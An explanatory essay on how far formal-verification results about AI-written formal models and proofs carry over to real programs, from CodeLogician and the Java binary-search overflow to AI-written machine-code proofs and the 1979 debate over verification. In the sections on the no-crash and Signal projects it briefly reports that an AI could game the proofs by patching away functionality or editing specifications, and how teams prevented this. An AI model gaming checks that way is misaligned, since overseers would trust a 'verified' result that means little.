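# What counterexamples, proved goals and generated tests establish about software when an AI wrote the formal model

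## What a verification tool reports, and about what

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that software or hardware behaves as intended, or to find where it does not. Testing runs a program on particular inputs, while a verification tool works on a mathematical description of the program and can draw conclusions that cover infinitely many inputs at once. Formal verification has long depended on specialists because someone has to write the description in a language the tool accepts, then state in that language what the program should do.

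Language models (LLMs), AI systems that write text and code, now do some of this writing. *Imandra CodeLogician* (Lin, Abdallah and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model translates ordinary code, at present Python, into a formal language. A reasoning engine named ImandraX then proves or refutes statements about the translation. The system can also generate these statements from comments in the source code, using a command listed in *CodeLogician Agent*, a reference page from Imandra, the company behind the system. A programmer may therefore see the word "proved" without having read either the translation or the statement. How much the proof establishes about the running code depends on what the tool reasoned about.

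### Code, formal model, goal, proof and checker

The running code is the program that people depend on, as a real machine executes it. The tool instead reasons about the formal model, a mathematical description of how a program or system behaves. In CodeLogician, the formal model is itself a small program, written in a subset of the language OCaml that has no side effects. Imandra has given this subset an exact mathematical meaning, so ImandraX can treat every program in it as a piece of logic. Translating Python into this subset takes substantial rewriting. Loops become recursive functions, and a variable that changes over time becomes a value passed from one function call to the next. Autoformalization is the translation of code or prose into a formal language by a language model.

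A verification goal is a statement about the formal model that the tool should prove or refute. Many goals consist of a precondition, which is an assumption about a function's input, and a postcondition, which is a claim about its output. Goals are meant to capture the specification, a precise statement of what the program is supposed to do, but they capture only the parts that somebody has written down.

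A proof is a chain of logical steps that ends in the goal. A proof checker is a program that accepts or rejects a finished proof, and its kernel is the small core that does the accepting. Finding a proof can take large, complicated software, but checking one only requires following its steps, so people who trust the checker don't need to trust the software that found the proof. When ImandraX proves a goal, it produces a proof object that others can check independently, according to Imandra's *Introduction*, the opening chapter of the CodeLogician tutorial. Even a checked proof depends on a trusted base, which is everything that must be right for the proof to hold of the running program but that the proof does not check. The trusted base includes the compiler, the hardware, and the match between the formal model and the code.

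In a small example from the same tutorial, a Python function returns x·x when x is negative and x otherwise. A comment above it contains a request to verify that the function "always returns a positive value". The language model writes the formal model and turns the comment into a goal, which ImandraX confirms. But the function returns 0 when x is 0, so the claim in the comment is true only if "positive" includes zero. A reader who sees only the verdict cannot tell that the goal uses this reading.

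### Four kinds of report

A proved goal holds for every input that the formal model admits. If the goal fails, the tool may return a counterexample, which is a concrete input or run of the formal model that breaks it. Lin and colleagues give an example from a trading venue, where the goal was that the ranking of orders is transitive, meaning that if one order ranks above a second and the second above a third, the first ranks above the third. ImandraX returned three specific orders, with types, quantities and times filled in, that violate this. Imandra reports a failure of this kind in the rules of the bank UBS, where the formal model came from the bank's own description in a regulatory filing. That counterexample shows that the ranking rule in the filing is not transitive, but it doesn't show whether the bank's software followed that rule.

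The tool may also reach no conclusion. bmc4j, a checker for Java code, returns "unknown" if its engine crashes, time runs out, or it has not followed a loop for enough iterations. None of these is evidence that the goal is false.

The remaining kind of report is a set of generated tests. ImandraX can divide a function's inputs into regions, each containing inputs that the formal model treats in the same way. For each region, it gives the conditions that define it, a description of the output, and sample points. Lin and colleagues show this for a discount rule with four regions: premium customers get 20 on orders above 100 and 10 otherwise, and standard customers get 10 on orders above 100 and 0 otherwise. For standard customers with large orders, the tool picks an order of 101 and writes a Python test that expects 10. The source of a test's expected output is called the test oracle. Here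 the oracle is the formal model, since the 10 came from there and not from a customer contract or a person's judgement.

### How the tools search, and where they stop

An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver takes a formula about integers, lists and other data and looks for values that make it true. To prove a goal, a tool gives the solver the goal's negation. Values that satisfy the negation are a counterexample, and if no such values exist, the goal is proved.

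A model checker explores the possible runs of a system described as states and transitions. This suits goals about time, such as "every request eventually gets an answer". In *2-Valued and 3-Valued Abstraction-Refinement in Model Checking*, Grumberg (2022) names memory as the main limit, because the number of states explodes as systems grow.

With a proof assistant, a person or a program writes the proof and the kernel checks each step. This allows arguments that no automatic search would find, but a failed attempt usually leaves the user with an unfinished proof and no counterexample.

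Many tools mix these methods. *The Imandra Automated Reasoning System (system description)* (Passmore, Cruanes and colleagues, 2020) describes the predecessor of ImandraX, which combines solver-style search with proof by induction. Passmore and colleagues almost always search for counterexamples first, because formal models and goals of real systems usually have flaws at first. They attempt the inductive proof once the search finds no more counterexamples.

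That first search can only go so far, because a loop or a recursive function can run for any number of rounds and a solver cannot unfold it forever. Bounded model checking therefore fixes a depth k, unfolds the formal model k times, and checks whether any run of that length breaks the goal. Lecture slides from TU Graz (2022) show a procedure that stops and reports a violation if the solver finds one, and otherwise raises k and tries again. This procedure can establish correctness only if somebody knows the largest k that matters. A finite formal model has such a number, which Clarke, Kroening and colleagues call the completeness threshold in *Completeness and complexity of bounded model checking*. If no counterexample of that length or shorter exists, none exists at all, but the threshold may be far too large to reach. Programs that handle lists of any length may have no such threshold. A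 tool that limits the size of the data, say to lists of five elements, likewise leaves larger cases unchecked.

Imandra's *Unrolling*, a documentation page, gives the example of a function that counts down from x until it reaches 0 and then returns 1, so it returns 1 for every integer. ImandraX unfolds functions for 100 steps by default. Given the goal "if x < 99, the function returns 1", it reports "Proved". Given the same goal with x < 100, it reports that it has reached the maximum number of steps, although this goal is also true. If the user sets the limit of 100 by hand, ImandraX reports the second goal as "Proved up to (N_steps 100)", which sounds better but is the same bounded result.

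Induction removes the bound. The function returns 1 at 0 and below, and whenever it returns 1 for x − 1 it returns 1 for x, so it returns 1 everywhere. Goals without recursion, over simple data and linear arithmetic, don't need induction because, according to Imandra, unfolding them always ends in a proof or a refutation.

### When a result carries over to the code

All of these results are about the formal model. We can say when they are also about the code by defining three sets of behaviours. A behaviour is whatever the formal model records about a run, such as an input and the resulting output. Let C be the real program's behaviours, described in the formal model's terms, M the behaviours that the formal model allows, and G the behaviours that satisfy the goal.

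A proof shows that M lies inside G. If C also lies inside M, then C lies inside G, so the code satisfies the goal. If some behaviour of the code falls outside M, the proof does not establish whether that behaviour satisfies the goal.

A counterexample is a member of M that lies outside G. It shows a real failure if it also belongs to C. Otherwise it is spurious, which means that the formal model allows it but the real program cannot produce it. Knowing in advance that every counterexample will be real requires the opposite inclusion, M inside C. Without that inclusion, someone can still check a single counterexample by running the code on it. When both inclusions hold, C and M are the same set. This is full conformance, which means that the formal model and the real code have the same behaviour.

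People who use model checking have long built formal models that deliberately allow runs the real system cannot make. Grumberg gives the example of a traffic light that goes from red to green to yellow and back to red. The goal is that the light always returns to red. To save states, the formal model merges green and yellow into one state, "go". The real light can pass from green to yellow, so the model needs a transition from "go" to "go", which also allows a run that stays in "go" forever. The tool reports this run as a counterexample, but it is spurious because the real light cannot behave this way.

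The merged formal model is an over-approximation, which means that M contains all of C and more. Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues prove in *Counterexample-guided Abstraction Refinement* that for such models a proof carries over to the original system, while a counterexample may not. Their method checks each counterexample against the original system and splits merged states until no spurious counterexamples remain. The theorem covers goals about all behaviours, but not goals of the form "some run reaches this state", because that run might be in M but not in the program.

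Ordinary testing errs in the other direction, because the runs a tester observes are only part of C. A failure in one of those runs is real, but if they all pass, the rest of C is still unchecked. O'Hearn (2020) quotes Edsger Dijkstra's remark that testing is good at showing bugs but "hopelessly inadequate for showing their absence". Grumberg also describes formal models that combine an over-approximation with an under-approximation. A result of "true" or "false" on such a model also holds for the real system, but the result can be "indefinite" when the model is too coarse to decide.

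In all these methods, a fixed rule puts a transition into the formal model wherever the program has one, and a theorem about the rule establishes the inclusion. A language model that reads code and writes a formal model follows no such rule. It can leave out a branch, which puts part of C outside M, invent a case, which puts part of M outside C, or do both in one translation. Lin and colleagues assert that the result is functionally equivalent to the source "at the chosen level of abstraction". To assess this, they list the regions of the formal model so that mismatches become visible. ImandraX can prove that the regions together make up the formal model, but that proof concerns only M, so a person or a tool still has to compare the regions with the code. How often translations go wrong is an empirical question.

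Two features of CodeLogician change the size of M. When code calls an outside library, the formal model can declare the library function as opaque, with a type but no content, and the tool must then allow for any result of that type. This makes M larger, so proofs are more likely to carry over to the software, but there are also more spurious counterexamples. Users or agents can then make M smaller by adding axioms, which are assumptions about how the library behaves. If the library violates an axiom, M leaves out real behaviours. Imandra's *Commands* reference page warns that axioms are dangerous and need extreme care, since the engine accepts them without proof. In the worst case, two axioms contradict each other and M is empty. Since the empty set lies inside every G, the tool can then prove any goal vacuously, with a valid proof that constrains nothing.

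### A correct proof about code that fails

One line of Java is enough to show both inclusions fail. It computes the middle of a range:

```java
int mid = (low + high) / 2;
```

The goal is that if 0 ≤ low ≤ high, then low ≤ mid ≤ high. Suppose the formal model uses integers of unlimited size, as a translation into Imandra's language would by default, because Imandra's integers are the ordinary mathematical ones. The goal is then true. Since low ≤ high, the sum low + high is at least 2·low and at most 2·high, so halving it and rounding down gives a mid between low and high. A tool reports "Proved", with no bound attached, and every proof checker will accept the proof.

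A Java `int` has 32 bits and can hold nothing above 2,147,483,647. If a sum is larger, Java keeps only the lowest 32 bits, and Oracle's *Chapter 15. Expressions*, part of the official definition of the language, specifies that addition never throws an exception. Take low = 1,500,000,000 and high = 1,600,000,000, which satisfy the precondition:

- The true sum is 3,100,000,000.
- Java stores 3,100,000,000 − 4,294,967,296 = −1,194,967,296.
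- Half of that is −597,483,648, so mid is far below low.

The behaviour (1,500,000,000, 1,600,000,000, −597,483,648), written as (low, high, mid), is in C but not in M, where the same inputs give a mid of 1,550,000,000. So C does not lie inside M, and the proof does not carry over to the code. M does not lie inside C either, because the formal model also allows values of low, such as three billion, that no Java `int` can hold. The proof itself is correct, and a second proof checker would accept it. If the code had been in Python, whose integers have no upper limit, the same proof would have carried over. The goal x + 1 > x, an example in Imandra's *Commands*, is likewise true of all integers but false in Java for the largest `int`.

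Bloch (2006), in *Extra, Extra*, reported this overflow in the binary search he had written for Java's standard library, where it had been for about nine years before it broke someone's program. Binary search finds an item in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the range, and the line above does the halving. The same error was in Jon Bentley's textbook *Programming Pearls*, in a version that Bentley had proved correct and then tested. It went unnoticed for two decades because it can occur only when an array has about a billion elements or more, which nobody had in the 1980s. Academia Sinica's *a survey of binary search* records that programmers have since argued over whether the bug is in the algorithm or in the integer type. In the terms used here, Bentley's argument was right about M, but the programs that people ran were in C.

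Changing either the formal model or the code can repair the mismatch. If the model uses 32-bit arithmetic, the tool refutes the goal with a counterexample that also makes the Java code fail. Alternatively, the programmer can change the code to `low + ((high - low) / 2)`, as Bloch suggests. When 0 ≤ low ≤ high, no step of this calculation leaves the 32-bit range, so Java and the formal model agree on every input the precondition allows, and the proof applies to the Java code even if the model uses unlimited integers.

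Without the precondition, the goal for the original line claims low ≤ mid ≤ high for all inputs, and the tool can return low = 3 and high = 1 as a counterexample. Then mid is 2, which is less than low. Java also computes 2, so the counterexample is real for this line taken alone. In Bloch's binary search, however, the line is inside a loop that runs only while low ≤ high, so no caller can make it run with these values. Whether this counterexample belongs to C depends on whether C describes the line or the whole search. Lin and colleagues list missing preconditions first among what counterexamples often reveal, ahead of gaps in the formal model and errors in the specification. Telling these apart from a fault in the program requires looking at the code around the line, which the formal model of a single line leaves out.

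## The case that machine-checked proofs can carry trust when AI writes them

Some researchers and companies believe that a proof is equally good evidence whether a person or a language model wrote it. A sound proof checker rejects every invalid proof, so an unreliable author can at worst waste computing time. In *Prediction*, Martin Kleppmann (2025) counts proof writing among the best uses of language models for this reason. "It doesn't matter if they hallucinate nonsense", he writes, because the checker forces the model to try again. People still have to read the proved statement and the assumptions behind it, but they don't have to read the proof.

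Machine checking alone would not have caught the overflow bug in Java's binary search, since any checker would have accepted the proof about unlimited integers. In autumn 2026, however, several teams published AI-written proofs about compiled machine code, which didn't require anyone to translate the program into a formal language.

### An untrusted author and a small checker

Two projects that predate language models support the argument. seL4 is a microkernel, the small central part of an operating system that controls memory and the processor. It took about two person-years to build and twenty to verify, according to Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) counts 8,700 lines of C and 200,000 lines of proof, or 23 lines of proof per line of code. CompCert is a compiler, a program that translates source code into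 machine instructions. Its developers proved, in the proof assistant Coq (since renamed Rocq), that the translated program behaves as the C source prescribes. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) lists CompCert among the first major successes of large-scale software verification. CompCert's proofs are eight times as long as the compiler, according to the developers of the verification language Dafny in *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025).

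Users of either system can rely on it without reading the proof. Few teams followed these examples because hardly anyone could pay for so much expert work, but language models now do much of it.

Leonardo de Moura, who leads the development of the proof assistant and programming language Lean, gives the fullest version of the argument in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (2026). He wants a kernel of a few thousand lines to check every step of every proof, so that users don't have to trust the language model, the search tools or any human advice. Programmers can also write a second kernel independently, in another language, and run the same proofs through it. An error in one kernel would then go unnoticed only if the other had it too. De Moura adds that the company selling the AI should not also control the verifier, because that would be a conflict of interest. He has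 an interest in recommending Lean over rival tools, as the essay does, but the case for a small kernel applies just as well to Rocq.

On this view, the main human job is to write specifications. De Moura suggests a shortcut for programs that have to be fast. A person and an AI together write a slow, simple version that is obviously correct, then the AI writes a fast version and proves that the two are equivalent. He accepts that some specifications, such as one for a voting system, contain decisions about values. Writing these specifications formally lets people inspect those decisions but doesn't settle them.

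His main example is an experiment by Kim Morrison, an engineer at the organisation that develops Lean. Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose language model, converted zlib, a widely used compression library written in C, into a Lean program. The Lean program passed zlib's existing tests. Claude then proved that compressing any data smaller than one gibibyte, at any compression level, and then decompressing it returns the original. The theorem is three lines long and quick to read, but a careful reader must also check how `compress` works, because the equation would also hold if both functions returned their input unchanged.

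This theorem is about the Lean program, so its guarantee covers only people who run that program, and only if Lean's own compiler works correctly. For people who run the original C library, the test suite is the only evidence that the two behave alike. De Moura plans to replace existing software with verified versions, so for him this difference is a reason to switch.

De Moura also argues that proving exposes hidden assumptions, because a wrong assumption leaves a step that nobody can prove. This often happens, but the midpoint proof is an exception. The assumption that integers have no upper limit made the goal easier to prove, so no step failed and the proof did not expose it.

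### Starting from the machine code

Processors execute machine instructions, which a compiler produces from source code, such as C or Java, and stores in an executable file, also called a binary. A proof about source code therefore carries over to the running program only if the formal definition of the source language is right and the compiler conforms to it. The CompCert project addresses the second condition by proving its C compiler correct.

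A proof about machine code starts from the finished binary. It needs a formal semantics of the instruction set, a mathematical description of how each instruction changes the processor's registers and memory. The binary's bytes and this description together determine the formal model of the program, so the trusted base includes neither the compiler nor the definition of the source language. If a compiler mistake breaks the goal, the mistake is in the bytes, and no valid proof of the goal exists.

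Suppose a programmer writes the line with the midpoint error in C and compiles it for a 64-bit processor that uses RISC-V, an open instruction set. The compiler would normally choose a 32-bit addition instruction, and the machine description defines that instruction as the chip executes it, so the sum overflows in the formal model too. The goal therefore fails without anyone having to remember that the program's integers are finite.

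Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, gives two further reasons for working at this level. One machine description covers code from many compilers and languages, including handwritten assembly, and it is simpler than a full description of a source language. However, the proofs are larger. Lim and colleagues add that low-level details can hinder a proof, and that a prover may need to recover some of the source code's structure.

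Source-level proofs are cheaper, and AI agents write those too. In *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026), agents wrote about 125,000 lines of proof for cryptographic code written in Rust, at an estimated few dollars per line of Rust. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) describes a system that took 11.4 hours and $466.99 in fees to verify curve25519-dalek, a library that the messaging app Signal uses. People supplied the specifications of the library's public functions and a set of trusted facts, and the system worked out the rest. In both projects, fixed tools rather than a language model connect the Rust code to the logic. Both still depend on the Rust compiler being correct, and the curve25519-dalek proof doesn't cover the faster versions that use vector instructions.

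### 239 proofs that a program never crashes

On 22 October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem, a formal verification company, published the largest project of this kind. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) starts from the argument that AI can now easily find and exploit bugs, so defenders need proof that code is free of them. The teams took their goals from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that fuzzes open-source software, running it on huge numbers of random inputs and watching for crashes. Each project in OSS-Fuzz supplies a fuzz harness, a short program that passes the random bytes to the library. Fuzzing cannot rule out a crash on an input it has not tried. Claude's task was to prove, for 239 of these harness entry points in 123 libraries, that no input causes a crash.

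Lim and colleagues describe a pipeline that compiles the library and its harness into a single, self-contained RISC-V binary. For C and C++, the compiler also inserts checks that stop the program when it accesses memory it shouldn't or performs an operation that the language leaves undefined, since these errors can otherwise pass silently. The pipeline then generates the entire theorem mechanically from the binary and Theorem's formal descriptions of RISC-V and Linux processes. Claude writes a proof in Rocq, and Rocq's kernel checks it.

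The theorem is that for every input smaller than 64 MB, the program terminates normally and so never loops forever, with no memory-safety violation or failed assertion, whatever the modelled operating system replies and however it lays out memory. Some harnesses also check results, for example by compressing data, decompressing it and comparing the output with the original, and the theorem covers these checks too. The teams can raise the 64 MB limit, but each new limit requires a new proof.

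Claude found hundreds of bugs. The Russian news site OpenNET (2026), in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI*, names a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library that reads XML files. Other faults appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which fuzzing is unlikely to reach. When Claude found a real bug, it patched the library, and the pipeline generated a new theorem for the patched binary. Claude could misuse patches to remove functionality and make the proof easier, because the easiest program to prove free of crashes is one that does nothing. The teams therefore penalised patches, gave extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affects, and logged and audited every patch. Where Claude changed the code, the theorem applies only to the patched library and does not cover users of older releases.

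The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). Comparing that with seL4's twenty person-years overstates the new method's advantage, because the seL4 team proved that the kernel meets its specification, which is much more than proving that it never crashes. Lim and colleagues write that the cost of the language model's output, among other things, still has to come down.

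Published counts of the proof lines disagree. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) and OpenNET both give 180 million, while *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) gives a billion and links to Anthropic's post. The lower figure fits the reported proof sizes better. OpenNET reports about 600,000 lines for a binary of 18,000 instructions, and Lim and colleagues give 600,000 as typical. At that size, 239 proofs would total about 143 million lines, while a billion lines would require more than four million per proof.

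### What the no-crash theorems leave out

The theorems describe a program with a single thread, a fixed memory budget and no shared libraries. Most people run these libraries differently, as Anthropic points out in a passage that Leip quotes. They use x86 or ARM processors and load the standard C library, glibc, as a separate file at run time. Their binary comes from the same source code as the one in the theorems, but it is a different binary. The proof removes the compiler from the trusted base only for the RISC-V binary. To extend the result to an x86 binary, a user has to assume that two compilers and two standard libraries treated the source code in compatible ways.

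The proof also covers only the calls that the harness makes to the library, usually one fixed series. Lim and colleagues wrote a small library to illustrate this. Its harness opens a data stream, reads from it once and closes it, and this never crashes. But the reading function compares the requested length with the total size of the stream instead of the amount left. On a stream of 64 bytes, a program that reads 40 bytes twice will run 16 bytes past the end. Reading twice is a legal use of the library, but the proof does not cover it because the harness reads only once.

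Lim and colleagues then examined 29 libraries for which Anthropic and Theorem had released proofs, and found that the harness called on average 22.1% of the functions each library offers to other programs. For cJSON, which reads and writes JSON data, it called 6.5%. They built replacement harnesses that turn the input bytes into any legal sequence of calls, which raised the average to 89.3%. Ordinary testing with these harnesses revealed new bugs. Nobody has yet proved the corresponding theorems, which are harder because the proof has to cover call sequences of any length.

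None of this counts against the proofs. The harness is part of the statement, which this view leaves people to read. A harness is short, so a programmer can read it and quickly find out which calls the theorem covers, information that the word "verified" beside a library's name doesn't give.

### Signal's encryption

Google DeepMind followed on 10 November 2026 with a more ambitious goal. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) proved security properties of libsignal, the reference implementation of the protocol that encrypts Signal messages. They left libsignal's code unmodified and worked on machine code for AArch64, the 64-bit ARM instruction set that most phones use. As in Anthropic's project, the theorems concern a harness binary. DeepMind's harness sets up sessions between two people and exchanges messages, and it does not include all of libsignal (EconoTimes,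 *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness*, 2026).

The proofs cover two parts of the protocol: the handshake, in which two phones agree on a first secret key, and the "Triple Ratchet", which keeps replacing the keys as the conversation goes on. They establish four properties:

- Handshake secrecy: no outsider learns the key that the two phones agree on.
- Authentication: the person at the other end is who they appear to be.
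- Forward secrecy: someone who steals today's keys cannot read earlier messages.
- Post-compromise security: after such a theft, the conversation becomes secure again once the phones have exchanged fresh keys.

Each of these holds under assumptions about the cryptography. Chaudhuri and colleagues give both symbolic and computational proofs. A symbolic proof assumes perfect cryptography, so an attacker can intercept, alter and invent messages but can never decrypt one without the key. A computational proof lets an attacker try to break the cryptography, and shows that success would require solving a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible. If somebody found a fast way to solve that problem, the theorem would remain true but messages would be at risk.

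"Never crashes" needs little explanation, but "forward secrecy" and the protocol itself both require long formal definitions. An AI agent drafted the specification in Lean under human guidance. Other agents then searched for proofs on their own, and the system accepted a proof only if Lean's kernel checked it against the approved specification. This prevented agents from making their task easier by editing the specification.

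*Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) reports "over three million lines" of proof, and the technical report published the same day gives a more exact total of about 6.5 million. The proof depends on about 26,000 lines of specifications and AArch64 semantics that people have to trust. That is one trusted line for every 250 lines of proof, so people have much less to review. Still, 26,000 lines is about three times the length of seL4's C code, and reading them takes expertise in both cryptography and processors.

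### An ordinary x86 program

Most servers and many personal computers use x86 processors, whose instruction set is much harder to describe than RISC-V. The security firm Zellic and its partner V12 began work on a Lean description of x86 programs under Linux in mid-September 2026, and Leip announced the first results on 30 October. These include a proof about every run of a complete program that contains its own copy of glibc, from when Linux starts the program until it exits. Leip believes it is the first published proof of this kind.

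Even a simple program runs a lot of code before it reaches `main`, where the programmer's own code begins. By Leip's account, an x86 program with glibc typically executes about ten times as many distinct instructions before `main` as a RISC-V program with musl, the smaller standard library used in Anthropic's proofs. Part of this start-up code compares two pieces of text. The musl comparison routine has 14 instructions on RISC-V, while the version that glibc selects on Zellic's test machine has 316, including 45 jumps. Because the proof is about the binary, it has to cover all of these instructions.

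The theorem guarantees that every run that reaches `main` ends in a specified way, but a run may crash or get stuck during start-up. In that case, the theorem limits only what the program might have done up to that point, such as what it wrote to the screen. The theorem also assumes the exact processor of Zellic's test machine, an operating system that never refuses a request for memory, and no outside interference. The release, which Zellic calls a research preview, shows that such proofs are possible for x86 but does not yet approach the scale of the RISC-V work.

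### One machine description for every program

In all three projects, a language model wrote the proofs, and in two of them it also helped to write something that people must trust. But the same fixed rule, rather than a language model, produced each program's formal model from the program's own bytes and a description of the machine. In CodeLogician, by contrast, a language model writes a new formal model for each piece of source code. Similarly, in the experiment that Tolmach and Klaus (2026) discuss in *The proof is in the spec*, Claude wrote its own formal version of a software toolkit before looking for bugs in it. When a language model translates each program afresh, every translation can contain new mistakes, so a reviewer who checks one translation learns little about the next.

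A machine description can be wrong too, but Leip points out that the work of reviewing it is spread over all the programs that people verify with it. Engineers can also run the same instructions on a real chip and compare the results.

The three machine descriptions have different origins. For the no-crash proofs, Theorem supplied the descriptions of RISC-V and Linux and Claude wrote the proofs, so the descriptions and proofs came from separate companies, as de Moura recommends. Outsiders have had little time to review them because Anthropic released some of the trusted components only in October 2026, when it invited independent verification. DeepMind's AArch64 semantics is part of AlphaProof Code, so DeepMind provided both the proving agents and the machine description, and only the checker came from elsewhere. Zellic used language models with expert guidance to build its framework, including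 the x86 description. This puts AI at least partly inside the trust boundary that de Moura draws, and trust in the description depends on how well the experts reviewed it.

A description that many groups share gets more scrutiny. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026), researchers used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to verify the compiled kernel of xv6, a small teaching operating system. They designed the overall proof themselves, and their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as the paper. For the processor, they used an existing description of RISC-V written in Sail, a language for describing instruction sets. The work uncovered 11 bugs in xv6 and one in the Sail description. Such a mistake in a shared description can undermine every proof that uses it. A single correction fixes the description for all of them, although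 the affected proofs then have to be rerun.

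## The case that a proof about an unreviewed formal model says little about the program

Unlike a shared machine description, a formal model that a language model writes for a single program may never be read by anyone. Critics argue that even a flawless proof about such a formal model establishes little about the program, because neither the running code nor what anyone wants it to do appears in the proof. Versions of this argument go back to the 1970s, and the replies made then worked better against those versions than they do against the present one.

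### Proofs that nobody reads

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, argued that mathematicians trust a theorem because of what other mathematicians do with its proof. The author explains the proof to colleagues at a blackboard and circulates a draft, and referees read it before a journal publishes it. Others then restate the result in their own terms, generalise it and use it in their work, which gives them many chances to notice a mistake. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring countries differ, and eleven years passed before Percy Heawood found a fatal flaw in it.

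De Millo and colleagues wrote that nobody treats program proofs this way, because the proofs are long, dull and shallow. They imagined a programmer who feeds a 300-line program to an automatic verifier and comes back to a 20,000-line proof and the word "VERIFIED". No one will read the 20,000 lines, so the programmer has to take the word on faith and doesn't learn the limits within which the program works. Such faith can also make software less safe. The designers of Euclid, a programming language intended for verified programs, made no special provision for handling run-time errors because they thought verified programs should not have any.

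De Millo and colleagues also predicted that no verifier would ever report "VERIFIED" for a large real-world system, and projects such as seL4 and CompCert have since proved them wrong. Two of their objections don't depend on that prediction. First, people's requirements are informal and a program is formal, so some step between them must be informal. Second, comparing a program with its specification is useful only if people derived the two independently. In practice, programmers change the program after reading the specification and change the specification after watching the program fail, so a mistake in one can end up in both.

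The journal printed several pages of letters that November. In *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs*, Pomerantz and Glazer (1979) welcomed the paper. Pomerantz, a manager in business computing, wrote that he now knew why he shouldn't look for formal proofs of his programs. In another letter, W. D. Maurer, who worked on verification, replied point by point and compared verifiers to compilers. Programmers once translated their programs into machine instructions by hand, and many objected when compilers took over. Later they trusted the compiler and stopped reading its output. Maurer hoped people would come to trust verifiers in the same way.

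Leslie Lamport also wrote to the journal, arguing that a theorem's correctness should not be decided by a general election. In a later note on his *Letter to the Editor* (1979), he said the paper made excellent observations but objected that it compared sensible engineering without verification to a naive idea of verification. He admitted that quite a few people held that naive idea.

Thirty years later, Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan (2009), in *Social processes, program verification and all that*, pointed to proofs that machines could check better than people could. Thomas Hales had proved the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack equal spheres, using a great deal of computation. After three years the referees believed the proof but could not check it thoroughly, so Hales started a project to check it with theorem provers. Asperti and colleagues agreed with the 1979 paper that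 mathematics and programming are social activities, but saw machine checking as an aid to both.

A checker can replace the people who read a proof, but not those who read the specification. Maurer accepted this. He distinguished program correctness, where a program meets its specification, from specification correctness, where the specification is what the users wanted, and he held that only program correctness can be proved. He also described the gap that later hid the midpoint bug. He wrote that a proof about source code can ignore how many bits the machine uses for a number, but is then incomplete until somebody proves the machine code correct as well.

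Maurer's answer on independence was weaker. He replied, correctly, that the mathematical part of the work remains necessary, but comparing a program with its specification still cannot reveal a mistake that they share. In another of the letters, Joshua Turner, who worked at an insurance company, went further. He argued that a machine-readable specification is itself a kind of program, so a verifier can only show that two encodings agree, not that either one does what people asked for.

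### Theorems and physical machines

The philosopher James Fetzer thought that De Millo and colleagues had reached the right conclusion for the wrong reasons. In *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988), he distinguished algorithms, which are abstract, from programs, which cause a physical machine to do things. He argued that proofs can give certainty about abstract objects, but that claims about what a machine will do are empirical, so evidence can support them but never make them certain. Fetzer concluded that verification could not guarantee a program's performance, even in theory.

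Some computer scientists had made claims that provoked this attack. C. A. R. Hoare wrote in 1969 that people can in principle deduce every consequence of running a program from its text, using purely deductive reasoning. The logician Jon Barwise quoted the passage when he reviewed the controversy for mathematicians, and a reader pointed out that he had left out the phrase "in any given environment". Barwise answered that the phrase didn't settle the matter, because "environment" can mean either a computer's physical surroundings or a mathematical description of them.

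Barwise (1989), in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, treats program verification as applied mathematics. Calculations of a planet's orbit are also about a mathematical model, and the results apply to the planet as far as the model fits it. Barwise called the mistake of confusing a model with the thing it describes the "Fallacy of Identification". He thought mathematical models of computers were better than most, because people build computers and know how they work. He worried more about models of a computer's users and surroundings.

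In *The Very Idea of Program Verification* (1989), John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, used the example of a program that directs landings at an airport. He explained that mathematics alone can settle whether the program gives the right instructions for the data it receives. Proving that the aircraft land safely also requires a theory of how the sensors and pilots behave.

Fetzer later wrote in an online discussion that he had always accepted program verification as a possible branch of applied mathematics. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, finds Fetzer's argument valid only against people who would give up testing altogether. There were such people, since McCarthy described the goal of verification as eliminating tests on individual cases. By contrast, Paulson reports that the seL4 developers still test their verified kernel, checking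 its speed, the parts that the proof assumes are correct, and whether its interface is the one they intended.

Ladkin (2019), in *Fetzer*, gives a much shorter refutation of the claim that nobody can verify a real program. Every program, including one that runs on real hardware, meets a specification logically equivalent to "true", and the proof takes one step. But this refutes the claim only by using a specification that places no constraint on the program.

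Treating verification as applied mathematics answers Fetzer, but Barwise held that a proof about a computer deserves as much trust as other applied mathematics only if people have similar evidence that the mathematical model fits. Engineers have that evidence for their equations because they have built many bridges with them. If a language model has just written a formal model of one program, and nobody has compared that model with the program, the evidence doesn't exist yet.

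### A chip that sellers called verified

A proof can cover much less than the whole product, as in the early case of the Viper microprocessor. A research establishment of Britain's Ministry of Defence designed the Viper for uses such as civil aviation and nuclear power plants. Sellers advertised it as verified, and claimed in one advertisement that the proof extended down to its logic gates. Avra Cohn, who carried out the formal proofs at Cambridge, knew of no proof that went that far.

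In *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification*, Cohn describes a proof she had completed, which shows that an abstract description of a chip agrees with a still more abstract description of its instructions. Both descriptions use the same expression to stand for the arithmetic unit, so the proof did not depend on what that unit does. It would have succeeded even if the unit added numbers wrongly.

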